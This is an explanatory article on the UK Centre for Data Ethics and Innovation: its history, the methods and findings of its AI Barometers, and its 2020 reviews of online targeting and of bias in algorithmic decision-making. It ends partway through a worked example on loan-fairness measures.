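# The CDEI's reviews of online targeting and of bias in algorithmic decision-making

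## What was the CDEI, and what did its AI Barometers measure?

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a body inside the UK government that advised ministers on data and artificial intelligence. It had that name from 2018 to 2024. In 2020 it published two reviews at the government's request. The February review covered online targeting, the use of data about people to choose what content or adverts each of them sees. The November review covered bias in algorithmic decision-making, meaning systematically skewed and unfair outcomes when an algorithm makes or helps make a decision. The CDEI also ran two surveys of expert opinion, the AI Barometers of June 2020 and December 2021.

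### An adviser without powers

The Chancellor confirmed plans for the centre in the Autumn Budget of 2017, according to the Royal Statistical Society's response to the government's consultation. In June 2018 the government named Roger Taylor as chair. Taylor had co-founded the healthcare data firm Dr Foster and was then chair of Ofqual, England's exams regulator. The government announced both reviews in the October 2018 Budget, before it had settled how the centre would run. The sponsoring ministry, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), set out the rules on 20 November in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) and announced the rest of the board the same day.

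Legally the CDEI was an advisory committee of DCMS. The ministry's civil servants staffed it, and its chair answered to the Secretary of State and had to agree each year's work programme with that minister. Taylor told a House of Commons committee that it had £2.5 million for its first twelve months. Under its terms of reference, it was to analyse the opportunities and risks of data and AI (including gaps in regulation), identify best practice, and advise the government on what to do. It could not make or enforce rules. Some respondents to the consultation wanted it to have a power to request information, but DCMS left all such powers to a future law, so a company could decline to show the centre its data. Charities and academics also worried that a body so close to industry would struggle to challenge bad practice, while businesses complained that there was too much emphasis on ethics and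 too little on innovation.

The government took on one obligation, which the CDEI described as being "bound to consider and respond publicly" to recommendations. The terms of reference set no deadline for this, but elsewhere in the same document DCMS promised a response to substantive recommendations within six months. The promise was not legally binding, and the government's letter of July 2021 came more than six months after each review. DCMS had described the set-up as interim and said it would put the centre on a statutory footing, as most respondents wanted, but it never did so.

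### What became of the body

Taylor's term and the first board's both ended in July 2021, according to the CDEI's review of its first two years. On 10 September, ministers announced a new role and a new advisory board for the CDEI in a written statement (Parallel Parliament, 2021). They had concluded from an internal review that innovation with data needed "more active support". The new chair was Edwina Dunn, who had been a member since November 2018 (Dunn, 2023, *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board*). The new terms of reference, in *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (CDEI, 2021), describe a different sort of organisation from that of 2018. The CDEI now aimed to run projects in partnership with other organisations, and the board was not responsible for the final sign-off of publications. The board closed on 9 September 2023.

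By February 2024 the CDEI was part of a new ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit on 6 February. DSIT said in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the new name reflected its mission more accurately. The minister Ian Murray (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, that the remit had not changed with the name, though the functions had evolved since 2018.

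The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit lasted less than a year. In January 2025 DSIT dispersed its teams, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Work on the public sector, including algorithmic transparency, went to the Government Digital Service. Work on AI assurance (ways of checking that systems do what their makers claim) went to an AI Opportunities Unit, and the researchers who studied public attitudes joined a Digital Inclusion team. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT itself, moving the Government Digital Service to an enlarged DCMS and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, as set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the think tank Institute for Government, Dunlop called this a mistake and mostly a return to the arrangements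 before 2023. The CDEI has no separate successor today, although part of its old work is back in DCMS, where it began.

### How the 2020 Barometer worked

The CDEI created the Barometer to find out which uses of AI and data most needed the government's attention. It covered five sectors: health and social care, energy and utilities, financial services, criminal justice, and digital and social media. For each, the CDEI (2020) recruited a panel of about 25 to 30 specialists from government, regulators, industry, universities and civil society. It put the total number of participants at over 100 in the report and over 120 in a blog post at the launch (CDEI, 2020).

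Staff first read the policy and research literature, interviewed experts, and condensed the results into around 25 risks and 10 opportunities per sector, each a sentence or two long. Panellists then assessed the risks in two online surveys, one for likelihood and one for impact. Each question showed two risks, and the panellist picked the one more likely to happen in the next three years or, in the impact survey, the one that would do more harm. If two risks seemed equally likely, perhaps because both were already happening, the panellist chose the one whose effects would come sooner. The surveys used comparisons instead of numerical ratings because people are better at comparing two things than at rating one by itself.

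Software turned these choices into scores. The standard model for such data, Bradley–Terry, gives each statement *i* a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that a judge will pick *i* over *j* with probability $e^{\theta_i}/(e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j})$. The software finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. The CDEI reported the results on a scale from 0, for the statement panellists most consistently put lowest, to 100, for the one they most consistently put highest. It then ranked the risks by likelihood score multiplied by impact score. Around 17 to 20 people scored each sector. Together they made over 4,700 choices in ten surveys, or roughly 25 per person per survey.

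The CDEI used a rougher method for opportunities. Panellists met in workshops, amended the list, and voted live on how large each benefit was and how hard it would be to achieve. They rated each opportunity separately instead of choosing between them, and they disagreed a lot, so many averages fell near the middle of the scale. The CDEI thought pairwise comparison might have been better for opportunities too, but had trouble finding a platform that could do it live. Its division of opportunities into "easier" and "harder to achieve" is therefore less well supported than its ranking of risks.

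### One ranking, worked through

Criminal justice had 26 risk statements, which makes 325 possible pairs. At 25 choices each, a panellist would have seen fewer than a tenth of them, and the model had to infer the rest from everyone's choices together. One actual pair in the likelihood survey set the gaming of algorithmic systems (somebody manipulating the inputs to an offender's risk score, for example) against a lack of clear legal responsibility for decisions that algorithms inform. The CDEI published these top fives:

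| | Most likely | Most impactful | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facial recognition systems retain too much data | Entrenched over-policing | Facial recognition erodes privacy in public places |
| 2 | Lack of awareness and agreement on police use of facial recognition | Too little human oversight of algorithmic decisions | Lack of explainability |
| 3 | Lack of digital maturity | Biased decision-making algorithms | Biased decision-making algorithms |
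| 4 | Facial recognition erodes privacy in public places | Higher-impact cyberattacks | Lack of awareness and agreement on police use of facial recognition |
| 5 | Lack of explainability | Loss of public confidence in institutions | Facial recognition systems retain too much data |

The first two columns have no risk in common, so none of the risks the panel ranked as most likely were among those it ranked as most harmful. The combined list multiplies the two scores, which favours risks that score fairly high on both. With invented numbers, a risk that scores 100 for impact and 30 for likelihood gets 3,000, while one that scores 75 and 70 gets 5,250. This is how over-policing could top the impact column and still miss the combined top five, four of which come from the likelihood column.

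A score of 0 means only that a statement came last on its list, and the CDEI said that it does not mean zero likelihood. But because the scores are multiplied, a risk ranked last for likelihood gets a combined score of zero however terrible its impact would be. Adding the scores, or moving the scale's zero point, could have produced a different top five.

The CDEI presented the ranking to the panel at a workshop, invited objections, and spent most of the discussion of risks on three that were high on both scales. Its criminal justice chapter discusses facial recognition and algorithmic bias at length, with details that a ranking could not show. For example, panellists reported that some suppliers of facial recognition would not let third parties test their products for bias, and that prisons already used risk scores as a threshold for access to some rehabilitation programmes.

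### What came out on top in 2020

The CDEI's *AI Barometer* (2020) lists nineteen risks that appeared in more than one sector. The first five are bias that leads to discrimination, lack of explainability, under-resourced regulators, higher-impact cyberattacks and the failure of consent mechanisms. Each sector's panel also had its own concerns. The health panel ranked misinformation high, the social media panel was concerned about political micro-targeting and the market power of platforms, and the energy panel feared that the UK would use too little AI and miss its decarbonisation targets.

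The easier opportunities mostly saved time or improved back-office work and customer service. The harder ones included fairer court decisions, public health tracking and planning for decarbonisation. These needed several organisations to act together and often involved complex data about individuals. Taylor argued in the foreword that they would not happen without government support and a clear national policy.

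The CDEI's best-known conclusion was that public distrust was the fundamental barrier. It singled out three other obstacles (poor or unavailable data, uncoordinated policy, and secrecy about how organisations use AI) and argued that each increases distrust. People who distrust a technology will not use it or share the data it needs, and companies that expect a hostile reception will not invest in it.

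The claim about distrust is plausible, but it should be treated as an informed argument rather than a measurement. The CDEI based it on its own synthesis of the literature and the workshops, not on the survey scores, which ranked risks rather than barriers. "Loss of trust in AI" was fifteenth of the nineteen shared risks, and the CDEI noted that panels saw it as a major issue only in certain sectors, such as health and energy. "Loss of trust in institutions" was sixth. The panellists were also specialists giving their impression of what the public thinks.

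### The 2021 edition

The second and last Barometer came out on 17 December 2021. It covered recruitment and workforce management, education, and transport and logistics, three sectors that the pandemic had hit hard. The CDEI's *AI Barometer 2021* (2021) drew on more than 80 panellists and again used a comparative survey followed by workshops. The top risks common to all three sectors included biased algorithms, inaccurate tools, a lack of transparency about how organisations use AI and data, and consent procedures that give people no real control over their data. Low accuracy had ranked seventeenth of nineteen in 2020, but the two Barometers covered different sectors and used different panels, so its rise doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's views changed.

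The CDEI's *AI Barometer Part 3* (2021) reported that, in recruitment and management, the panel was most worried about discrimination and the monitoring of staff. Job applicants and employees bear most of the direct risk and usually have the least say in how the systems work. Their consent means little when they may lose the job by refusing. The greatest barrier in this sector was unclear governance, because employers have to piece together data protection, equality, employment and human rights law.

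Alongside the Barometer, the CDEI published a survey of 965 businesses in eight sectors, which the polling company Ipsos MORI carried out between March and May 2021. According to the CDEI's press release, *New research reveals the most pressing opportunities and barriers to trustworthy innovation*, 70% of businesses wanted more information on the legal requirements for collecting, using and sharing data, 23% had difficulty getting good data, and 43% reported limited technological capabilities. Among firms that had deployed data-driven technology extensively, 78% wanted further legal guidance and 87% wanted free or subsidised legal support.

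In the full report (CDEI, 2021), the 43% covers only businesses already using the technology, but the press release applied it to businesses in general. Of the 965 businesses surveyed, only 176 were users, while 101 were vendors and 688 were non-users. A sample of 101 has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points, and the CDEI urges caution about the vendor results and about comparisons between sectors. The non-users may be the more informative group. Among those with no plans to adopt AI, 62% saw limited benefit in it for their business, compared with 32% of those who did plan to adopt it, so law and data were not the main obstacle for many firms.

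### How much weight the rankings bear, and who used them

A Barometer ranking is decent evidence of what a particular group of well-informed people worried about most. The ten surveys of 2020 had an average reliability of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the CDEI counted 0.7 as good and 0.8 as excellent. Reliability here means how consistent the panellists' answers were, but consistent answers can still be wrong, especially when staff have drawn the statements from literature that the panellists have probably read. Scores are relative to the other items on the same list, so a 70 in energy does not mean the same amount of risk as a 70 in policing. Risks that nobody had listed before the survey opened could not get a score. Panellists also complained that "impact" covered harms to individuals, organisations and society that are hard to weigh against each other, and that likelihood was easy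 to confuse with frequency.

The CDEI hoped that the rankings would shape the agendas of policymakers, regulators and researchers as well as its own strategy. The clearest documented use is a modest one, in guidance on using AI responsibly in hiring that the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, a trade body, developed with the CDEI and published in December 2021. The CDEI described the guidance as building on insights from the Barometer. ITPro's *Most UK businesses say data regulations are stifling AI innovation* reported that the 2021 findings were helping the CDEI and the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence to develop the coming AI White Paper. In its press release, however, the CDEI said only that the two bodies were working closely on the White Paper and that the White Paper would highlight the role of assurance. In the same release, the CDEI tied the three priorities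 of its own 2021/22 work programme to the government's National Data Strategy.

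## What did the online targeting review find and recommend?

The CDEI's *Online targeting*, published on 4 February 2020, contained the centre's first formal recommendations to the government. The CDEI concluded that targeting is useful and that most people don't want it stopped, but that the largest platforms were using it with little outside scrutiny. It called for a new regulator to oversee targeting systems, access to platforms' data for outside researchers, and more control for users. It did not ask the government to ban any kind of targeting.

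### How targeting works

The review covers two uses of targeting: personalised adverts and recommendation systems, the software that ranks posts, videos or products for each user. Both run on the same cycle:

1. A company records what people click on, watch, search for and buy. It does this on its own service and often elsewhere, through trackers in other companies' apps and websites. The CDEI cited research that found a Google tracker in 88% of Android apps and a Facebook tracker in 43%.
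2. Software combines these records into a profile of each user, which may include guesses about things the user never disclosed, and predicts how that user would respond to each available item.
3. The software ranks the items by predicted response and shows the top ones first.
4. The user clicks, keeps watching or scrolls past, and the company records that as well.
5. The new records go back into the model, which adjusts its predictions for that user and for similar ones. Then the cycle starts again.

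The same data and software can produce different rankings, depending on which user response the company chooses to maximise. A platform that wants to grow quickly may maximise clicks, while one that wants to keep users for years may prefer a measure such as time spent reading an article.

Platforms make the predictions in two main ways. Content-based filtering compares items, so somebody who has watched three videos about repairing bicycles gets a fourth. Collaborative filtering compares people, so if many other users who watch bicycle repair videos also watch videos about baking bread, it will recommend those too, although the two subjects have nothing in common. Many platforms combine both methods.

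In an appendix, the CDEI explained how recommendation systems can lead people to more and more extreme videos without anybody intending it. Some systems turn words and images into lists of numbers and learn which ones go together in users' behaviour. People who watch a recipe for Thai red curry often move on to green curry, so the software links the two. If enough people moved on from green curry to funny cats, it would link those as well. A drift towards extreme videos is another such pattern, and the software can't detect that it is harmful unless somebody has labelled the content.

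Advertisers choose who sees their adverts. The CDEI gives the example of a Facebook advert aimed at male Star Wars fans aged 18 to 34 in Wales. Advertisers can also upload a list of their customers, or ask for "lookalikes", such as the 1% of Facebook's users who most resemble those customers. Outside the big platforms, many websites sell advertising space by real-time bidding. When somebody opens a page, the publisher sends information about the visitor to many companies, which bid instantly, and the winner's advert appears.

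With recommendations, the platform itself chooses what to show people, usually to keep them on the service. Keeping them there gives it more data and more chances to show adverts, so targeted recommendations and targeted advertising make each other more profitable. According to company figures in the review, recommendations accounted for 70% of views on YouTube and 35% of purchases on Amazon.

### Why distribution matters as well as content

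The review's central argument is that the harm content does depends on how it spreads as well as on what it contains. The CDEI gave the example of a conspiracy video on a video-sharing service. The video is unlikely to pose much risk if 10 people see it, but the risk is much greater if the service shows it to millions, targets those most likely to engage with it, and places it next to other videos promoting the same theory.

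Health misinformation can be dangerous even with a small audience if it reaches the people most likely to act on it. The CDEI mentioned anti-vaccine groups that had used Facebook to target new mothers. Even harmless material can do damage if a system overwhelms a vulnerable person with it. Targeting has less to do with problems such as trolling and bullying than with disinformation or polarisation.

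If the argument is right, a regulator that only decides which posts should come down will miss much of the problem. The argument also suggests a milder remedy than removal, which is to leave a video up but stop recommending it. Some platforms already did this with content that came close to breaking their rules. This doesn't solve the free-speech problem, since somebody still has to decide which videos to demote. The CDEI claimed only that its approach went "some way" towards addressing that problem.

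### How good the evidence of harm was

The CDEI called the evidence on harm from targeting contested and wrote that "beyond anecdote, little empirical evidence is available". It did not claim to have proved that targeting does widespread harm. The quality of the evidence varies a good deal between personal autonomy, democracy and discrimination, the three areas it examined.

On autonomy, the review cited experiments in which people were 40% more likely to click on adverts matched to their psychological traits, and 50% more likely to buy. This is evidence that targeting can influence people, though that influence isn't necessarily harmful. On mental health, the Royal College of Psychiatrists saw growing evidence of an association with social media use but said a lack of research made it hard to identify causes. The review also describes a large randomised trial in which people who deactivated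 their Facebook accounts became somewhat happier and less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. That is better evidence than most, but the trial can't isolate the effect of targeting because participants gave up Facebook entirely.

The evidence on democracy is weaker. The CDEI reported conflicting findings on the existence and effects of "filter bubbles", in which each user sees a narrower range of content. It also said it was unclear whether platforms' systems or human psychology had caused the spread of polarised content. One study it cited found that false news stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. But users decide what to retweet, so this finding doesn't show how much the ranking software contributed.

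The evidence is strongest for discrimination. In 2019 Facebook settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union over tools that let advertisers exclude people by race, age or sex from adverts for jobs, housing and credit. Researchers had also found that young women saw fewer adverts for science and technology jobs, and that Asian men were more likely to see adverts for taxi-driving jobs.

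The evidence of benefits was no better. An NHS body in Essex advertised mental health services on Facebook to men aged 18 to 45, and referrals rose by 36% over a four-week trial. This looks like a simple before-and-after comparison, which can't rule out other causes.

The CDEI responded that the platforms held most of the relevant data, so a lack of evidence of harm did not show that there was none. That is a good argument for getting access to the data, but it isn't evidence of harm, and the CDEI didn't treat it as such in most of its recommendations.

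### What the public thought

The review relies heavily on research into public opinion. Ipsos MORI's *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* (2020) describes discussions with 147 people aged 16 and over, who each attended two sessions in June and July 2019. Eighty-seven, a mixed sample of local adults, met for full days in London, Tamworth and Cardiff. The other 60 met in the evenings in four other places, in groups for 16- and 17-year-olds, people from ethnic minorities, people with financial difficulties and people with experience of poor mental health. The participants heard from experts, discussed hypothetical cases and tried to change their settings on real platforms.

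Most participants liked targeting at first and included some form of personalisation when Ipsos MORI asked them to design an online service. They knew about adverts and "recommended for you" labels but not that software also arranges social media feeds. Many overestimated how far companies go to collect data, assuming that phones were listening through the microphone, and underestimated how much companies can infer from ordinary browsing. All of them said they were shocked by the scale of targeting, including those who considered themselves data savvy.

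Participants initially wanted to ban extreme or unreliable content, but support for bans fell as they considered who would decide what to ban. By the end, most saw real value in targeting but were too worried about it to be sure they supported it. A smaller group thought the benefits clearly outweighed the harms, and a group of similar size thought the reverse.

Ipsos MORI followed this with two waves of an online survey in December 2019 and January 2020, of 2,280 and 2,239 adults aged 16 to 75 in Great Britain. The best-known results all come from the sample of 2,280:

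- 61% preferred oversight by an independent regulator, and 17% preferred to leave improvements mainly to industry.
- 36% felt that they had meaningful control over how services personalised what they saw.
- 82% found it acceptable for the NHS to target people who would benefit from a flu jab, while 19% accepted a gambling company targeting people likely to want to place a bet.

The question wording, given in Ipsos MORI's annex, makes some of these findings less clear-cut than they look. On regulation, people chose between two statements, one for a regulator that mentioned a greater burden on organisations, and one for self-regulation that mentioned having to trust that industry was doing enough. Almost half of those who favoured the regulator agreed only "a little more" with that side, so the CDEI's word "overwhelmingly" is too strong, though the majority is solid. Not everyone outside the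 36% felt powerless, since 38% disagreed that they had meaningful control and most of the rest were neutral. People also felt more in control when the question named a service they used, with 42% of Facebook users reporting a lot or a fair amount of control.

The gap in support between flu-jab and gambling adverts is the most robust finding, because it is large and fits a pattern. Support was 62% for a clothes company looking for customers and 35% for a political party trying to persuade undecided voters. The type of data mattered less than the purpose. Support for the flu-jab adverts was 80% when the NHS used only age, gender and location, and still 71% when it used browsing, shopping and social media activity.

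The CDEI summarised the survey loosely in two places. It reported that 68% thought public services should use personal data to target services and advice, but that figure combines the 49% who also wanted more individual control and stricter rules with the 19% who chose the unqualified answer. It also reported that 40% thought targeted political adverts had a negative effect on "people's voting intentions", when the question was about their effect on general elections. A respondent could think such adverts harm elections without changing many votes.

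### Why existing regulators could not cover it

The review covered eight regulators: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA); the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA); the communications regulator Ofcom; the Financial Conduct Authority; the Gambling Commission; the Electoral Commission; and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). The CDEI studied their powers and interviewed all of them except the EHRC, which enforces discrimination law. Its doubts about whether the EHRC could check targeted job adverts on a large scale are therefore based only on documents.

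Targeting makes any regulator's work harder because people can't see what others are shown. A newspaper reader who sees a discriminatory job advert can complain, but someone who is never shown an online advert doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

The CDEI had two main objections to relying on data protection law to regulate targeting, even though targeting uses personal data. First, the ICO can judge whether a company used data lawfully, but it may not have the remit to decide what a good recommendation is, or how to balance privacy against freedom of expression. Second, the law relies on consent, but few people read the terms or change the default settings, and hardly anyone can work out what a complex system will do with their data. Even informed consent to each recommendation isn't consent to where months of recommendations may lead. The CDEI accepted that the law also requires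 fairness and accountability, and that the ICO's new code on children's data would help.

Competition law has a different weakness, which is that more competition might push platforms either to offer safer services or to compete for people's attention by any means. In its *Response to Interim Report* (2020), a short letter to the CMA about the CMA's study of online platforms, the CDEI accepted that competition regulation could help with some of the risks.

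Other regulators covered only parts of the problem. The ASA depended on industry funding and information that platforms chose to give it, and it didn't regulate political adverts. The Electoral Commission could fine campaigners no more than £20,000 and couldn't make platforms reveal how they had targeted an advert. New European rules for video-sharing services would not apply to other user-generated content. The CDEI didn't trust self-regulation to fill the gaps. It cited a French government team that had studied Facebook with the company's cooperation and complained that after three months "we had nothing tangible".

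### Making platforms answer for their systems

The government's Online Harms White Paper of 2019 had already proposed a legal duty of care towards users and a regulator to enforce it, a role that later went to Ofcom. The CDEI recommended that this regulator should also oversee targeting, through a code of practice. The code would be "systemic", meaning that it would deal with how companies run their systems and not with individual posts. It would consist of general principles, and a platform could depart from the regulator's examples of good practice if it could justify its own approach. Platforms might have to document:

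- what each targeting system is for, how it works and what data it uses
- how they weighed the risks to users, especially children and vulnerable people, and to human rights
- what control users have, and what they can do if they think the system has harmed them
- what share of views came from recommendations, and what categories of content the system recommended.

The last item would add new information to the public debate if the regulator published it. The others are mostly companies' accounts of their own decisions, so the CDEI wanted a way to check them. Under its proposal, the regulator could require platforms to give independent experts secure access to their data for an audit, a power modelled on the Financial Conduct Authority's power to commission reports on a firm from "skilled persons". The regulator could also fine companies, name them publicly and order them to comply, and it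 would have a statutory duty to protect freedom of expression and privacy. The CDEI wanted the regulator, the ICO and the CMA to have formal arrangements for deciding which of them should handle each case.

The CDEI also wanted the duty of care to cover advertising, which went beyond the White Paper's focus on user-generated content. The ASA's rules placed the main responsibility on advertisers. This worked reasonably well with big brands that feared bad publicity, but much less well with the many small advertisers that could buy targeted adverts cheaply. Broadcasters already had to ensure the adverts they showed followed the rules, and the CDEI thought platforms should have similar responsibilities.

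The review proposed a separate code for public bodies, covering ethical oversight, transparency and individual control over data. The code was partly meant to encourage public bodies to use targeting, which the CDEI thought they could do more, for example to promote vaccination or training. But it also thought they had to meet a higher standard, because they hold sensitive data and people may fear state control.

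### Opening up the data

Audits would test whether a platform was following the code, but would not settle larger questions such as whether recommendations damage mental health. The CDEI therefore recommended a second power, to require platforms to give independent academic researchers access to their data, because voluntary schemes had disappointed. In 2018, for example, Facebook set up Social Science One, a partnership with social scientists, but then failed to provide essential data it had agreed to share.

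The regulator might have its own interest in the results, so the CDEI suggested that a separate expert body decide on applications. This body would weigh each project's value against users' privacy and the platform's commercial interests, and platforms could appeal its decisions. Researchers would work under rules adapted from those of the Office for National Statistics, in some cases on particular computers in secure rooms.

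Some of the proposed safeguards could have undermined the purpose of giving researchers access. Only researchers at recognised academic institutions would qualify, which would exclude journalists and campaign groups. The expert body would approve only projects "aligned with public policy objectives", and in some cases researchers might have to sign agreements that prevented wide publication. A government that disliked a line of research, or a company that feared its results, could have used these conditions to obstruct it.

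The CDEI also wanted the law to require public archives of three kinds of advert:

| What the archive would show | Political | Jobs, credit and housing | Age-restricted products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the advert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who paid, and how much | Yes | No | No |
| Intended audience and targeting method | Yes | No | No |
| Who actually saw it, in aggregate | Yes | Yes, such as by age and sex | Yes, such as by age |
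| Clicks and shares | Yes | No | No |
| Make-up of the workforce, for comparison | No | Yes | No |

Platforms such as Facebook already ran archives of political adverts, but each used its own definition of "political" and its own format. The CDEI wanted a common definition that covered lobbying and applied outside election periods, and a single code for each advertiser so that researchers could track the advertiser across platforms.

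The archive for jobs, credit and housing would include only characteristics that platforms routinely collect, such as age and sex, so it could not have revealed the pattern in taxi-driver adverts that the review itself cites. The CDEI set this limit because it did not want to encourage platforms to guess people's ethnicity or religion. It left the wider question of collecting such data to its review of bias.

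The CDEI also proposed a body through which platforms could share information about networks of fake accounts that inflate likes and views to manipulate recommendation systems. Researchers had bought 25,000 likes, 20,000 views and thousands of comments and followers for €300.

### Giving users more control

The CDEI admitted that this was the hardest part. Workshop participants had struggled to find and use privacy settings, and many thought companies had made this difficult on purpose. The CDEI backed the CMA's proposal for a "Fairness by Design" duty, which would require platforms to design privacy choices that help people make informed decisions, and the riskiest platforms to test those designs on users. The CDEI also recommended clear labels on paid electoral adverts, with some information about the targeting, and better coordination between the many small campaigns that teach people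 about the online world.

The review's most ambitious idea was to support data intermediaries, organisations that manage people's personal data, or negotiate over it, on their behalf. A person would tell one intermediary what they wanted instead of adjusting the settings of a dozen services themselves. An intermediary with many members might also bargain for better terms. Attempts to set up such organisations had had limited success because of technical difficulties and doubts about whether they could cover their costs, and a body that holds so much data creates privacy risks. The CDEI suggested that policymakers could explore an accreditation scheme and a test environment for developing common technical standards. This is much vaguer than the proposals on archives or audits, and it leaves open why platforms would cooperate and who would pay.

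### Why it proposed no restrictions

By 2020 other people had proposed limits on targeting, such as bans on the use of psychological data or lookalike audiences, or caps on how many people a campaign could target. The CDEI listed these proposals but adopted none. It gave its reasons in different parts of the review. The public valued targeting and did not want it stopped. The same tool can promote flu jabs or gambling, so banning it would also stop the good uses. There was also so little evidence about which practices did harm that any specific ban would have been partly a guess. The CDEI preferred to collect the evidence first, and expected that the regulator might set more prescriptive requirements later.

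I find this persuasive for techniques such as lookalike audiences, where the evidence was thin, but less so for vulnerable users. Workshop participants wanted targeting to be off by default for groups they considered vulnerable, and they did not think recommendation systems should aim to maximise engagement. The CDEI reported both views and acknowledged that default settings have a strong influence, but it turned neither view into a requirement.

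## What did the bias review find and recommend?

The CDEI's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, published on 27 November 2020, covers decisions that can change a person's life, such as who gets a job interview or a loan. The CDEI concluded that algorithms can repeat or worsen existing unfairness, but that it is much less clear whether they are more biased than the people who made the decisions before. It recommended that organisations measure how their decisions affect different groups, that public bodies publish how they use algorithms, and that the government explain how equality law applies. It did not ask for a new law or a new regulator.

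### How bias gets into a decision

An algorithm trained on past decisions will learn their flaws. Amazon trained a recruitment system on its existing employees and dropped it during development, after tests showed that it consistently rated women's CVs lower. Another company's model treated the name Jared as a key sign of a good applicant. Sometimes the data doesn't measure what the system is meant to predict. A system meant to predict reoffending may really predict who gets caught, since two people who behave the same way may not be equally likely to be arrested.

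The CDEI described several other routes:

- **Data selection.** If a group is scarce in the training data, the system will make more mistakes about it. This was the main cause of some widely reported errors in facial recognition.
- **Design.** A system told to get the most responses for the money may show job adverts mainly to men, because women cost more to advertise to.
- **Human use.** An official may follow a score without thinking, or ignore it when it conflicts with a prejudice.
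- **Feedback.** Police send more officers where a model predicts crime, make more arrests there, and so produce data that makes the next version of the model even surer about the area.

Deleting race, sex and other protected characteristics from the data often fails to prevent bias because other data can stand in for them. Postcode, for example, correlates with race. After the European Court of Justice barred insurers from charging men and women different rates, UK car insurers turned to factors such as occupation, car model and engine size, and men still paid significantly more. Some of that difference may reflect real risk, and no court had decided when pricing by risk becomes indirect discrimination.

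Deleting the data also makes bias harder to find. An employer can't calculate its gender pay gap without knowing which employees are women.

The CDEI's best example of the value of checking for bias is a 1988 case in which the Commission for Racial Equality found a British medical school guilty of discrimination. The school chose interviewees with a computer program that was biased against women and applicants with non-European names. Its developers had designed the program to match the admissions staff's decisions, which it did with 90–95% accuracy. The CDEI thought the staff's own biases would probably never have come to light without the program. Testers can easily check how a program would judge the same form under another name, which is hard to do with a person.

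### What it found in four sectors

The CDEI studied recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. It relied mostly on interviews, a public call for evidence and commissioned research, so its findings are better evidence of how organisations handle bias than of how biased their systems are.

In recruitment, employers commonly collected data on applicants' protected characteristics, but suppliers of hiring software had no British standard to test their products against. Many used the American "four-fifths rule", which has no standing in UK law. Under this rule, a hiring process is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's.

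Banks had much more experience with statistical models but often lacked the data to check their results for bias. One major bank knew its customers' sex and age and could test for bias on both, but many firms avoided collecting such information. The Data Protection Act 2018 explicitly allows the use of sensitive data to monitor equality, but several organisations that the CDEI spoke to believed that data protection law forbade collecting it.

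The main problem in policing was a lack of national guidance. Few tools were in operation, and each force set its own standards. A senior officer told the Royal United Services Institute, the think tank that did the research, that the result was "a patchwork quilt". The CDEI knew of no evidence that any UK police algorithm was racially biased, but it worried about the data, since Black people were 9.7 times more likely than white people to be stopped and searched.

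Councils' data was often poor and scattered across old systems, and the CDEI thought many councils would gain more from fixing this than from buying predictive software. Some councils had put off buying tools to identify people at risk because they couldn't afford to help everyone the tools would find.

### The exam results and public opinion

In summer 2020 the pandemic led all four UK nations to cancel school exams. They tried to replace the exams with teachers' assessments, adjusted statistically to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Many people thought the results were unfair, and all four governments changed their approach.

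The CDEI used the case to show how ideas of fairness can conflict. The exam authorities wanted to be fair to other year groups, to students whose teachers graded strictly, and to each student as an individual. A system can keep this year's grades in line with last year's and still give a student a grade that doesn't reflect their work.

Taylor, the CDEI's chair, also chaired the exams regulator Ofqual. After the controversy, he took no part in changes to the final version of the review. The CDEI had done most of the work before the results came out, and the review covers the episode only in a short case study.

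Deltapoll surveyed the public for the review before the controversy and again in October. Awareness that organisations use algorithms to support decisions about people rose from 57% to 62%. Among those aware, the share who disagreed in principle with a "fair and accurate" algorithm helping to make decisions about them rose from 19% to 23%. The CDEI saw no step change in attitudes. But Deltapoll had asked about a fair and accurate algorithm, so the results could not show whether people who had no objection in principle had stopped believing that real systems were fair.

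In an online experiment with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, participants moved money between banks that used algorithms in loan decisions. On average, they moved twice as much money away when told that the algorithms used social media data or data that could stand in for protected characteristics. Some still thought it was fair to use such data if it made the decision more accurate.

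### Four measures of fairness

To check an algorithm for bias, an organisation must first decide what a fair result would be. The AI company Faculty won a competitive tender to study the technical options, as it recounts in *The CDEI algorithmic bias report is a significant step forward* (2020). Faculty identified four measures as the most practical for developers. In the formulas below, $D=1$ means the lender grants a loan, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay it, $G$ is the applicant's group, $X$ is a legitimate factor such as income, and $S$ is a credit score.

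| Measure | What must be the same for every group | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants who get a loan | $P(D=1 \mid G)$ |
| Conditional demographic parity | The same share, among applicants with the same income | $P(D=1 \mid X, G)$ |
| Equalised odds | Share of good borrowers who get a loan, and share of bad borrowers who do | $P(D=1 \mid Y, G)$ |
| Calibration | Share who would repay, among applicants with the same score | $P(Y=1 \mid S, G)$ |

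Measures of fairness often conflict. The CDEI compared giving men and women equal chances of a loan overall with giving equal chances to men and women on the same income. It called the two mathematically incompatible because men earn more on average. A lender that favours higher earners generally can't do both, but one that ignored income could, so the CDEI's claim is slightly too strong.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 60 from group A and 40 from group B would repay. A lender with perfect foresight lends to everyone who would repay and no one else, so it satisfies equalised odds. But it approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which violates demographic parity.

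If the lender now approves 50 people in each group, the approval rates are equal, but the lender has to refuse 10 people in A who would have repaid and accept 10 in B who will default. Someone in A who would repay now has an 83% chance of a loan, compared with 100% in B, so equalised odds no longer holds.

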